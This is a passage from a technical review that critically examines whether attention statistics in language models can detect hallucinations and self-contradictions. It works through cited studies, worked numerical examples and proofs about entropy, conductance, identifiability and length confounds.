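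The score also depends on the total attention the source receives. The published formula does not rescale the weights on the source, so halving them all halves the score. The filter therefore partly measures the quantity that Lookback Lens was designed to capture.

Qi and colleagues compute the score twice for each head, once for attention to the source and once for attention to the model's own earlier words. They replay the models' responses by forced scoring and train a logistic regression on the scores. Like most of the earlier probes, theirs does not compare layers. They test it on RAGTruth, which covers document questions, summaries and prose descriptions of structured data, and on HalluRAG, a set of questions with retrieved passages. The table gives token-level AUROCs for three probes, each a logistic regression on features from every head.

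| Model | Features | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth data descriptions | RAGTruth summaries | HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Entropy | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Llama 7B | Lookback ratio | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.716 | 0.741 |
| Llama 7B | Fourier score | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Llama 13B | Entropy | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| Llama 13B | Lookback ratio | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.670 | 0.793 |
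| Llama 13B | Fourier score | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B | Entropy | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| Mistral 7B | Lookback ratio | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.797 |
| Mistral 7B | Fourier score | 0.910 | 0.886 | 0.804 | 0.813 |

The Fourier score beat the lookback ratio in ten of twelve comparisons, though the average gain was only 0.005 for Mistral and just under 0.02 for the Llama models. Grouping tokens into spans of eight produced larger gains, up to 0.10 on Llama 7B's summaries. Entropy, the usual measure of scatter, did worse than the lookback ratio in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

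These results show that the order of the weights contains useful information, but they do not establish that jumpy attention indicates unsupported text, because Qi and colleagues report the sizes of the probe's coefficients but not their signs.

They support the direction with a proof about a simplified model, in which each token belongs at random to one of $K$ topics. Under several assumptions, the expected roughness of a single layer's attention is at least a constant times

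$$1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

This factor is 0 for one topic, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. The minimum rises because neighbouring tokens more often belong to different topics, which makes their scores differ. But $K$ describes the text that the model reads, and the proof does not cover whether the output is true, so an accurate summary of a varied article would have the same minimum as an inaccurate one.

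Another result makes it doubtful that the jumps reflect a failed search of the source. On RAGTruth with Llama 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 using only attention to the source, 0.79 using only attention to the model's own words, and 0.82 using both. If the jumps came from a failed search, the probe should probably do much worse without attention to the source.

The signal also depends on the task. On data descriptions, a probe trained on document questions had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.86 for one trained on data descriptions. The Fourier probe did better than Lookback Lens in all six transfers between RAGTruth tasks, so some of what it learns carries over from one task to another. These results don't directly test contradiction, because the labels mark unsupported words, and "December" was merely absent from the passage.

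### Invented objects attract similar attention

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* reports that invented objects attract more similar attention than real ones. This finding concerns text that conflicts with a source, in this case an image. The study used 500 photographs and three models that read both images and text. Similarity was the cosine between the attention maps of two objects in the same caption.

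Errors can produce attention maps that look consistent with each other. Suppose an image has four regions, with a dog in the first and a bicycle in the third. Attention for "dog" might be (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and for "bicycle" (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05), giving a cosine similarity of 0.12. If the caption also mentions a bench and a handbag that are not in the picture, attention for those words has no matching region and spreads across all four. The maps might be (0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.25), giving a similarity of 0.96.

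Each of these invented objects has scattered attention in the ordinary sense, yet their two attention patterns are almost identical. The study supports the idea that diffuse attention accompanies errors, though it shows the diffuseness only in selected examples. It contradicts the idea that consistent attention indicates sound output. The study compares words rather than layers, but the even rows in the earlier three-layer example also agreed because their attention was spread out.

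The researchers attribute the effect to two competing pressures. The model should attend to regions it has already described to stay consistent with the caption so far, and to new regions to avoid repetition. When no recognisable object remains, attention disperses. Cropping the image to about a third of its area made hallucinations appear earlier in the caption, which fits this account.

However, position could explain some of the similarity. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so two of them are probably closer together than two real ones, and attention to the image may be similar at nearby positions regardless of the words.

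The same study provides some evidence against internal contradiction as the cause. The researchers gave the models five different prompts for each image. About 70% of the mentions of invented objects concerned an object that appeared under at least two prompts. Errors caused by conflicting readings of an image should be less repeatable, so many of these look like stable mistakes.

Errors can also accompany attention that is too concentrated. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) examined graphs and tables written out as text and found that attention gathered disproportionately on structural cues that serve as shortcuts. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* associates hallucination with several patterns, including diffuse attention to earlier tokens and tokens attending too much to themselves. A detector that flagged only scattered attention would miss the second pattern.

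### Contradictions in a supplied story

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, worked with texts that really are incoherent. They used short Dutch stories that end with a sentence containing "again" or "too". In one of them, Megan eats a yellow fruit but does not eat a green one, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. There are four versions:

| Fruit she ate | Fruit she did not eat | Is "again ate an apple" coherent? |
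|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | Yes |
| Apple | Pear | Yes |
| Pear | Apple | No, but "apple" has appeared |
| Pear | Pear | No |

The third version tends to produce a coherence illusion. Human readers slow down less at "apple" than they do in the fourth version, because the earlier mention makes the word seem to fit. All ten language models showed a similar effect. The surprisal of "apple" (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it) rose steadily from the first version to the fourth, so a matching word in the wrong place made the incoherent ending more predictable.

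The conflict is between two parts of a text that the researchers supplied. This is close to self-contradiction, except that the model wrote neither part. The researchers measured the entropy of each head's attention from the word "again" to earlier words, excluding its attention to itself. "Fragmented" here would mean that attention was spread over many earlier words. They did not compare layers with one another.

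Takmaz and colleagues compared the third and fourth versions of the story in three models. Some heads spread their attention more widely in the third version, while others concentrated it more. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, most of these heads were in the second half of the layers. They warn that diffuse attention does not necessarily mean confusion, because a model may need to gather information from several places.

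Even if every head had changed in the same direction, this comparison could not show that high entropy indicates incoherence. Both versions become incoherent only at the word "apple", and the causal mask prevents the earlier row for "again" from reflecting that word. At "again", Megan has eaten a pear, and the sentence could still continue with "pear". The versions differ only in whether the story has mentioned one kind of fruit or two, which is probably what the entropy reflects.

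The researchers then set the value vectors of the 25 heads with the largest differences to zero, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The surprisal of "apple" changed in the first three versions but not in the fourth. They conclude that these heads track what "again" refers to, including false matches. A simpler explanation is that the heads may just help the model repeat an earlier word, since the fourth version is the only one in which "apple" has not appeared before. In stories with "too", removing the same heads changed the surprisal in all four versions, which suggests that their role depends on the wording.

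As a second measure, Takmaz and colleagues calculated an "energy" that should be low when a token's query closely matches the key of an earlier token. They calculated it for "apple" itself, when the contradiction is already visible. In the medium GPT-2 model, the first version, which is coherent, had the highest energy, and the fourth had the lowest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coherence meant a good match.

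A probe on the model's final-layer vectors identified the correct version of the story 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers chose the best training stage using the test data, so this figure is somewhat inflated. The versions also differ in which words they repeat, and the probe could have relied on that. Still, the result suggests that the vectors may contain information about coherence whether or not attention is scattered.

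### Selected heads that separate valid from invalid inferences

Some heads seem to respond to logical conflict, but the evidence does not come from measuring how scattered their attention is. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of premises and a statement, and asked whether the statement was true. The premises used invented categories, such as "every jompus is a rompus", so stored knowledge could not help, and any conflict was between the statement and the premises.

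For a given head, their QK-score is the dot product of an answer's query with the key at the end of the statement:

$$S(\text{answer}) = q_{\text{answer}} \cdot k_{\text{statement}}.$$

They compute this score for "true" and for "false" and take the higher-scoring word as the head's answer. The score is computed without softmax, so attention to other tokens, including an attention sink, cannot reduce it. It also cannot be fragmented in any of the senses above, because it is a single number for one pair of tokens.

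Tulchinskii and colleagues used 600 labelled examples to choose the best head for each type of problem, then tested it on more than 1,000 others. The chosen head was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, even when the premises included irrelevant statements. This is some of the better evidence that a model can contain a signal that contradicts its output. A head may favour the right answer while later processing leads to the wrong one.

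Heads chosen this way did not always work on other datasets. The table shows one head from Qwen2.5-1.5B and two from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with their accuracy ranges across problems of different depths.

| Head | PARARULE Plus: head | PARARULE Plus: model's answer | Extended-Multi-LogiEval: head | Extended-Multi-LogiEval: model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 22, head 9 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.48–0.51 |
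| DeepSeek, layer 22, head 16 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.48–0.52 |
| DeepSeek, layer 21, head 12 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.48–0.52 |

The Qwen head's accuracy of 0.24 on one-step problems with two possible answers is informative, because reversing its answers would give 0.76. The head appears to change polarity between datasets, at least on these problems. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the answer format may be responsible, since one dataset uses "true" or "false" and the other uses "yes" or "no". If the format does affect the head's accuracy, the head is not responding to logic alone.

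The study does not report whether attention became more scattered when a statement conflicted with its premises. It suggests that averaging over all heads would be a poor way to find out, because only a few heads are useful and they can respond in opposite ways.

### Attention drift that follows the length of the prompt

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying the third kind of conflict, between the prompt and stored knowledge. They asked six models TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions and added text to the prompt over 15 rounds. GPT-4o wrote the snippets, and people checked them. Some snippets were relevant to the question and mixed facts with plausible-looking information. Others were facts about unrelated topics, which need not conflict with anything the model had stored.

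Here, "fragmented" attention would mean attention that spreads out and moves away from its starting state as text accumulates. The researchers compare attention between rounds, not between layers. They report that the Jensen-Shannon divergence levels off at about 0.69 within six to eight rounds, and they interpret this as a "locking threshold" after which false beliefs become fixed and ordinary corrections stop working.

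The curve flattens near 0.69 simply because this divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The published values were already between 0.674 and 0.679 in the first round, about 97% of the maximum, and were between 0.691 and 0.692 in the last.

Length alone could even produce the shape of the curve. Suppose attention starts on a single token and is later spread evenly over $N$ tokens, including that one. With $r = 1/N$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two rows is

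$$JS = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r \ln r - (1+r)\ln(1+r)\right].$$

If each round adds 167 tokens, this formula gives nearly the same values as the paper reports for Qwen2.5-7B with relevant snippets:

| Round | Tokens in the calculation | Calculated divergence | Published divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 0.6748 | 0.6748 |
| 3 | 501 | 0.6859 | 0.6861 |
| 7 | 1,169 | 0.6897 | 0.6897 |
| 15 | 2,505 | 0.6914 | 0.6913 |

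The figure of 167 was chosen to fit the first round, and real attention is never this even. But the calculation models only the increasing length of a text, not its content or any beliefs or errors.

The rank correlations also suggest that the measure reflects the number of tokens in the prompt. In every published round, they are identical to four decimal places for the two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the two Llama models also match each other. Two networks of different sizes are unlikely to rank hundreds of tokens in exactly the same way, but models from one family usually split text into the same tokens.

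Attention entropy did not level off. For Qwen2.5-7B with relevant snippets, its drift grew from 1.71 in round 7 to 2.03 in round 15. Greater drift also did not accompany more hallucinations. In the last round, all six models had a hallucination rate of 100% with irrelevant snippets and 90% to 92% with relevant ones, but entropy had drifted further toward scattered attention with the relevant ones in every model.

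Even that comparison may mean little, because the paper's scores show signs of error. From round 7 on, all six models score 0.8119 on a measure of similarity to the reference answers when given irrelevant snippets, and 0.8228 when given relevant ones. Models that wrote their own answers should not match so exactly. In rounds 7 and 15, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also have identical values on every measure of output quality. The paper therefore provides very little evidence for or against a link between scattered attention and contradiction.

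### A direct test of self-contradiction

None of these studies measures cross-layer agreement in texts with labelled self-contradictions, so the claim about layers remains untested. Testing it would not be especially difficult. Researchers could collect model outputs in which annotators had marked a contradiction, such as the one about Marta's brother, and make a consistent version of each, in this case by changing "no siblings" to "two siblings". The second sentence would stay the same, so its length and wording could not explain a difference in attention.

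The comparison would have to start at "brother", because the causal mask prevents the contradiction from affecting any earlier row of the attention matrix. It would also need a fixed pairing of heads and separate results with and without attention sinks. Because the edited text differs slightly from what the model wrote, the researchers should also check the result on contradictory and consistent passages that the model generated.

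If the claim is right, layers will agree less in the contradictory version. They could also plausibly agree more, because a model that detects the contradiction might attend strongly to "no siblings" across many layers. Agreement would then be highest where the contradiction is clearest.

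## What attention statistics cannot distinguish in principle

Even a careful experiment on sentences like the one about Marta's brother could find only contradictions that change the attention maps. Some errors leave every map unchanged, and a detector that uses only attention will miss them no matter how much training data it has.

### Two answers from the same attention

Suppose a model and a copy of it both have to complete "The capital of Australia is". The copy differs only in the value matrix of one head in the last layer. To simplify the arithmetic, this example includes only the tokens "capital", "Australia" and "is". In both versions, the head's attention weights from "is" to these tokens are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and only "Australia" has a nonzero value vector. Its two numbers are its support for "Canberra" and for "Sydney", and nothing else influences the prediction.

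| Version | Value vector of "Australia" | Head's output (0.6 times the vector) | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) | Canberra |
| Copy | (1, 2) | (0.6, 1.2) | Sydney |

Both versions produce the same attention maps up to the answer, because their earlier layers are identical and the last layer computes its attention weights from queries and keys before it uses any value vector. Any statistic computed from these maps, including cross-layer agreement, therefore gives both versions the same score.

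This can also happen in an unedited model, because many systems pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only candidates, scores of 1.2 and 0.6 give them probabilities of 65% and 35%. The original model will answer wrongly about one time in three, and its attention up to the choice will be the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The maps can differ once the model has written its answer, because the answer then has its own row. That row might show that "Sydney" fits badly with what the model computed about Australia. But the detector would be measuring how the model processes an error after making it, much as in forced scoring.

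The same construction works if the copy has a different MLP in its last layer. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) acknowledge in *Self-Attention as Transport* that their attention statistics do not capture value vectors, and that errors in those vectors can cause hallucinations without any unusual attention. They also cite evidence that MLPs store factual associations, so some hallucinations may come from an MLP failing to recall a fact.

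These examples use the last layer because a change there cannot affect attention in any later layer. A wrong value vector in layer 5, by contrast, alters the residual stream, from which all later layers compute their queries and keys. Early errors therefore probably leave some trace in later attention maps, though the trace may not look like scatter or disagreement.

### Attention to the wrong source

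A statistic can also miss an error that is visible in the attention map. Suppose a prompt contains two memos about a board meeting, a current one that says it is in Leeds and an outdated one that says London. The table shows two possible attention rows for the first token of the model's answer.

| Case | Opening marker | "Leeds" | "London" | The token itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current memo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
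| Outdated memo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both rows have an entropy of 1.09 nats. AttentionScore depends only on the last column, so it is the same for both. Lookback Lens cannot separate them either, because both cities are in the prompt. TOHA uses the strongest link to the prompt, which has a weight of 0.6 in both rows.

Eigenvalues discard the tokens' identities because renumbering the nodes of a graph rearranges the rows and columns of its matrix but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. SinkProbe discards them by sorting the sink scores, which Binkowski and colleagues present as a way to summarise attention without relying on what a token is or where it stands. If "Leeds" has a sink score of 0.03 and "London" 0.01 in one run, and the scores are swapped in another, the probe receives 0.03 followed by 0.01 both times.

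Statistics that compare rows from different layers preserve position, so they can detect that layer 10 attends to "Leeds" while layer 20 attends to "London", but not which memo is current. If every layer attends to "London", agreement is perfect even if that memo is outdated. A detector that treats agreement as a good sign would score this run higher than one in which most layers attend to "Leeds" and a few attend to the other memo.

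### Different attention, same output

Conversely, two different attention rows can produce the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are generally not identifiable when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries.

Suppose three tokens have value vectors that are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The attention row (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), which concentrates on the middle token, gives an output of 0.02 + 1.92 + 0.06 = 2. The row (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), which almost ignores that token, also gives 0.49 + 0.04 + 1.47 = 2. Their entropies are 0.20 and 0.78 nats, and their cosine similarity is 0.06. A coherence statistic would differ greatly between the rows, but the rest of the network would receive the same number from both.

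The general proof counts equations. A row for $T$ tokens has $T$ unknown weights. If the value vectors have $d$ numbers each, the output imposes at most $d$ equations, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds another. There are therefore at least

$$T - d - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. In the example, this is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the direction is (1, −2, 1). In BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, $d$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions.

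The new weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed, but it may have to be very small. For example, we can add up to 0.48 times (1, −2, 1) to the weights (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), but subtract only 0.02 times it before two of them reach zero. Most weights in a long text are close to zero, so many of the alternatives may be almost indistinguishable from the original.

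Brunner and colleagues' count also does not account for how a head produces its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors also limits which weights are possible. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can vary a row's scores in at most 64 independent ways. Many rows that would give the same output are therefore impossible for the head to produce unless the keys also change. The theorem shows that the output does not determine the weights, but it does not show that a trained model often moves between equivalent rows.

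Brunner and colleagues propose isolating the part of a row that affects the output. Their "effective attention" removes every component that the value vectors cancel. Both rows in the example have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43).

Brunner and colleagues compared raw attention in BERT with effective attention, which excludes the part that has no effect on a head's output. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the two were identical below 64 tokens, as the theory predicts, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked strongly on the marker that separates two passages, but effective attention did not. The marker acted like an attention sink, and most of the attention to it had no effect on the heads' outputs. In one passage, removing this attention revealed a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away, although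 they warn against drawing much from a single example.

Effective attention might be a better basis for comparing rows, but its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence no longer apply directly. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers an alternative called "efficient attention", which removes the ambiguity while keeping each row a probability distribution. Neither correction can expose every wrong answer. In the Canberra example, effective attention is (0, 0.6, 0) in both versions of the model, because the error is in the value vector.

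Comparing attention across layers also assumes that a given position holds the same word's content throughout the network. Brunner and colleagues tested this by training a small network to match each internal vector in BERT to a word in the same sentence. At layer 11 of 12, it identified the word originally at that position 82% of the time. Two late layers that attend to the same position are therefore probably using related content, but the assumption becomes less reliable with depth.

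### Conductance and the second singular value

Dahlem and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, treat an attention map as a transport network. Each token appears twice, as a query that collects information and as a key that supplies it. The weight $B_{ij}$ is the capacity of the link from key $j$ to query $i$. They normalise the map by dividing each column by the square root of its sum:

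$$M_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_u B_{uj}}}.$$

Conductance measures how hard it is to split this network into two separate parts. A group of nodes has a volume, which is the sum of the weights attached to its nodes. For any division of the network into two groups, we divide the total weight of the links between them by the smaller of their volumes. The conductance $\phi$ is the lowest value that any division gives.

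Finding this minimum is computationally impractical for long texts, so Dahlem and colleagues estimate it. They rank the nodes by a list of numbers computed from $M$, its second singular vector, then split the ranking at each possible point and keep the lowest conductance they find. They also use a separate statistic, the second singular value of $M$. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $M^{\top}M$, and the largest is always 1 here. The second, $\sigma_2$, is also 1 if the network falls into disconnected parts, and becomes smaller as the parts become better connected. The Cheeger inequality, a classical result about graphs, links the two quantities:

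$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi.$$

A text of two tokens is small enough to solve by hand. The first token can only attend to itself. Let the second give a share $a$ of its attention to the first and keep $1-a$. The best division separates the first token's two nodes from the second's. Only the link of weight $a$ crosses it, and the smaller volume is $2-a$. This gives

$$\phi = \frac{a}{2-a}, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{1+a}}.$$

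| Share given to the first token | Conductance | Second singular value | Cheeger bounds on $1-\sigma_2$ | Actual $1-\sigma_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.48 to 1.96 | 0.93 |

The bounds are wide, so $\sigma_2$ gives only a rough estimate of conductance. They are most informative when $1-\sigma_2$ is close to zero, which guarantees that some part of the network is only weakly connected to the rest.

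### Bottlenecks and diffuse attention

Dahlem and colleagues argue that both very low and very high conductance can indicate a fault. Low conductance can indicate a bottleneck, which they describe as attention concentrated on too few tokens. A model that summarises a long report while attending only to its last few words cannot use the rest. High conductance can indicate diffuse attention, spread so thinly that the relevant passage hardly stands out. If attention is perfectly even, the sentence that contains the answer gets no more weight per token than any other.

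They derive results for an idealised version of each, considering only divisions between earlier and later tokens. In window attention, each token attends evenly to itself and its nearest predecessors, $w$ tokens in all. If the text has $n$ tokens and the division comes after the first $t$, at most $w$ later tokens can reach back across it. Each has one unit of attention to give, and each side has a volume of at least its number of tokens, so the conductance of this division is at most

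$$\frac{w}{\min(t,\, n-t)}.$$

For a window of 10 tokens and a division halfway through a 1,000-token text, this is 0.02. Perfectly even attention, by contrast, has a conductance of at least 1/5 across any such division, however long the text, and the lowest value approaches 0.36 as the text grows.

These results concern the shape of the attention map. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that whether either shape accompanies errors is a separate question that depends on the task, and in their experiments the direction of the signal reversed between two hallucination benchmarks. A head that always attends to the preceding token has a conductance near zero, so something close to a bottleneck is its normal state. RAUQ relies on heads of roughly this kind, in which errors come with *less* attention to the preceding token.

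Describing low conductance as over-concentration also fails for attention sinks. In the last row of the table, almost all attention goes to the first token, yet conductance is close to its maximum of 1, and the same is true of longer texts. When every query draws on one key, any division of the network has to cut many of those links. A bottleneck in the mathematical sense is therefore attention confined to separate groups of tokens, such as neighbourhoods. Concentration on a single shared token produces conductance as high as that of diffuse attention, or higher.

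Dahlem and colleagues also calculate how much $\sigma_2$ varies between layers. This measure has a similar weakness to the spread of entropy across layers. Exchanging two columns of $M$ does not change its singular values, so layers that draw on different tokens can have the same $\sigma_2$. Low variation means that the layers have similarly connected networks, but not necessarily that they draw on the same tokens.

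### Orientation blindness

The central theorem of Dahlem and colleagues concerns the direction in which information flows. Transposing an attention matrix swaps its rows and columns, and therefore swaps the tokens that give attention with those that receive it. Any square matrix $M$ has a symmetric part, $(M + M^{\top})/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $(M - M^{\top})/2$. They prove that a statistic gives $M$ and $M^{\top}$ the same score if it depends only on the singular values of $M$ or on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. They call such statistics orientation-blind.

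The proof for singular values is short. Suppose $\lambda$ is a non-zero eigenvalue of $M^{\top}M$, so that $M^{\top}Mx = \lambda x$ for some vector $x$. Multiplying both sides by $M$ gives

$$MM^{\top}(Mx) = \lambda (Mx).$$

So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $MM^{\top}$, and the same argument works in reverse. The singular values of $M^{\top}$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $MM^{\top}$, so the two matrices have the same singular values. Transposing $M$ only swaps the two terms in $M + M^{\top}$, so the symmetric part is also unchanged.

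Dahlem and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $M$, the second token attends to the first, and $M^{\top}$ reverses this. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0. However, neither can come from softmax attention, because each has a row of zeros and the softmax weights in each row must sum to 1.

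A valid example needs a model without a causal mask, such as BERT. Suppose three tokens form a ring, and each gives 0.8 of its attention to the next token, 0.1 to the previous one and 0.1 to itself. Transposing this map swaps the weights on the next and previous tokens. Both are possible attention maps, and they have the same singular values, so no statistic based on singular values can tell them apart.

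### What the theorem costs a causal decoder

In a model that writes from left to right, the causal mask determines the orientation of the attention map. Transposing the map would make earlier tokens attend to later ones, which the mask prevents. The only exception is a map in which every token attends only to itself, and transposing that map changes nothing. A detector for such a model therefore never has to distinguish a map from its transpose, and it loses no information by ignoring orientation.

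The mask also lets us reconstruct the whole matrix from its symmetric part. In the earlier two-token text with $a = 0.5$, $M$ has an entry of 0.41 below the diagonal and 0 above it, so the symmetric part has 0.20 in both places. Since the mask forces the upper entry of $M$ to be zero, doubling the lower entry of the symmetric part recovers the original, apart from rounding. Reducing the symmetric part to a list of eigenvalues can still lose a lot of information, including which tokens received the attention, but that loss is unrelated to orientation.

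The theorem holds for matrices in general, but even without a mask it describes few pairs of attention maps that a detector would encounter. $M$ maps the vector of square roots of the column sums to a vector of ones, and $M^{\top}$ maps the ones back to those square roots. If every weight is positive, $M^{\top}$ can be the normalised matrix of another softmax map only if these two vectors are the same. This means every token must receive total attention of exactly 1, as in the ring, and any attention sink breaks this condition.

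Dahlem and colleagues suggest adding a measure of asymmetry, the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole matrix. This measure doesn't recover orientation, since a matrix and its transpose have the same value. In a causal decoder, it is zero only when every token attends to itself alone, so it can at least identify tokens cut off from the preceding text.

### Does LapEigvals belong to the blind class?

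LapEigvals, as Binkowski and colleagues define it, does not symmetrise the attention map. It subtracts the map from a diagonal matrix of average attention received, computed from the columns only. Dahlem and colleagues nevertheless list it among the orientation-blind methods, saying that it uses the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph. They did not test it, partly because they consider the theorem sufficient.

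The three-token map used earlier to derive these eigenvalues shows the difference. Its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). After transposing, each column sums to 1. The published rule divides each sum by the number of non-zero weights in the column, giving averages of 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The matrix is still triangular, so subtracting its diagonal entries from these averages gives the new eigenvalues.

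| Token | Eigenvalue for the original map | Eigenvalue for the transposed map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 |

The two lists differ even after sorting, so LapEigvals does not belong to the class as defined. They differ because the total attention a token receives varies from token to token, while the attention each token gives always sums to 1.

This correction has limited practical effect. If a map and its transpose are both valid softmax maps without a mask, all row and column sums equal 1. The diagonal matrix is then the same for both, and so are the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. LapEigvals therefore fails to distinguish the maps in the ring example, but for a different reason from the one Dahlem and colleagues give.

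They correctly classify AttentionScore as unaffected by transposition, since transposing a matrix does not change its diagonal. The score's inability to distinguish Leeds from London is a much more serious limit than its insensitivity to transposition. They incorrectly describe the lookback ratio as unaffected too. If the first of the three tokens is the prompt, the third token's ratio is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. In the transposed map, the third token gives no attention to either earlier token, so its ratio is undefined.

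### Consequences for the claim about contradiction

These results weaken the idea that an attention statistic measures coherence. Entropy and eigenvalues can be the same whether a model uses the right source or the wrong one. A sink counts as well-connected attention under conductance, although the head may be idle. Comparing layers directly avoids some of these problems, but the layers can agree perfectly while all using the outdated memo.

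The link between low coherence and internal contradiction is also weaker. Suppose the earlier layers of the edited copy in the Canberra example favour "Canberra" and the last layer overrides them with "Sydney". The claim is about this kind of internal conflict, yet the attention up to the answer is unchanged. Conversely, the attention rows (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) look contradictory but can have identical effects. The remaining link, from internal contradiction to bad output, does not involve attention, so these arguments leave it as uncertain as before.

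None of this rules out a useful correlation. The limits show that some errors can be invisible, not how common they are. Suppose a share $h$ of errors has attention maps with the same distribution as those of good outputs. A detector can only guess at these, so even if it separates all other errors perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{h}{2}.$$

If 10% of errors are invisible in this sense, the AUROC ceiling is 0.95. The best LapEigvals probe had an AUROC of 0.89 on TriviaQA, so by the same formula, at most about 22% of the errors in that test were invisible, ignoring sampling error. The other errors did not necessarily involve a contradiction, because a probe can also get part of its score from question difficulty or answer length.

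## Tests that control for length, dataset and model

Answer length is the simplest baseline for an attention-based detector, and on some benchmarks it is hard to outperform. Dahlem and colleagues tried to tell false answers from true ones by length alone, using 300 samples from each of three benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (a set of medical questions) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. A detector that reaches 0.9 on HaluEval may therefore be measuring little more than answer length.

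The direction of the correlation between length and falsehood also varies by dataset. Longer answers are much more often false in HaluEval (correlation 0.70), while shorter answers are slightly more often false in MedHallu (−0.21) and TruthfulQA (−0.13). The MedHallu AUROC looks high for a correlation this weak, which would normally give an AUROC of about 0.62, so the result may depend on the sample.

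### How length enters an attention statistic

AttentionScore varies with length because, when attention is perfectly even, token $i$ gives itself a weight of only $1/i$. Plain average self-attention has the same problem. For a text of $n$ tokens with even attention, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}.$$

This is 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100. The first token's sink score is the same sum, because each token $i$ also gives the first token a weight of $1/i$. Real attention is uneven, but the causal mask still lets later tokens attend to more positions, so length can also affect SinkProbe, whatever the text is about.

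A long prompt makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. After a prompt of 100 tokens, the average self-attention of the answer's tokens is 0.0097 for a 5-token answer and 0.0091 for a 20-token answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even this small difference would separate true answers from false ones perfectly if every true answer had 5 tokens, every false one had 20, and attention were always even.

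Dividing a feature by a function of length may not remove its correlation with length. In GPT-2, one eigenvalue feature that Dahlem and colleagues examined had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by the square root of the number of tokens overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.61.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Answer length can also affect the labels. Many researchers label answers as correct or incorrect automatically, by comparing their words with those of a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words have no match. With a threshold of 0.5, which several studies have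 used, the full sentence counts as an error.

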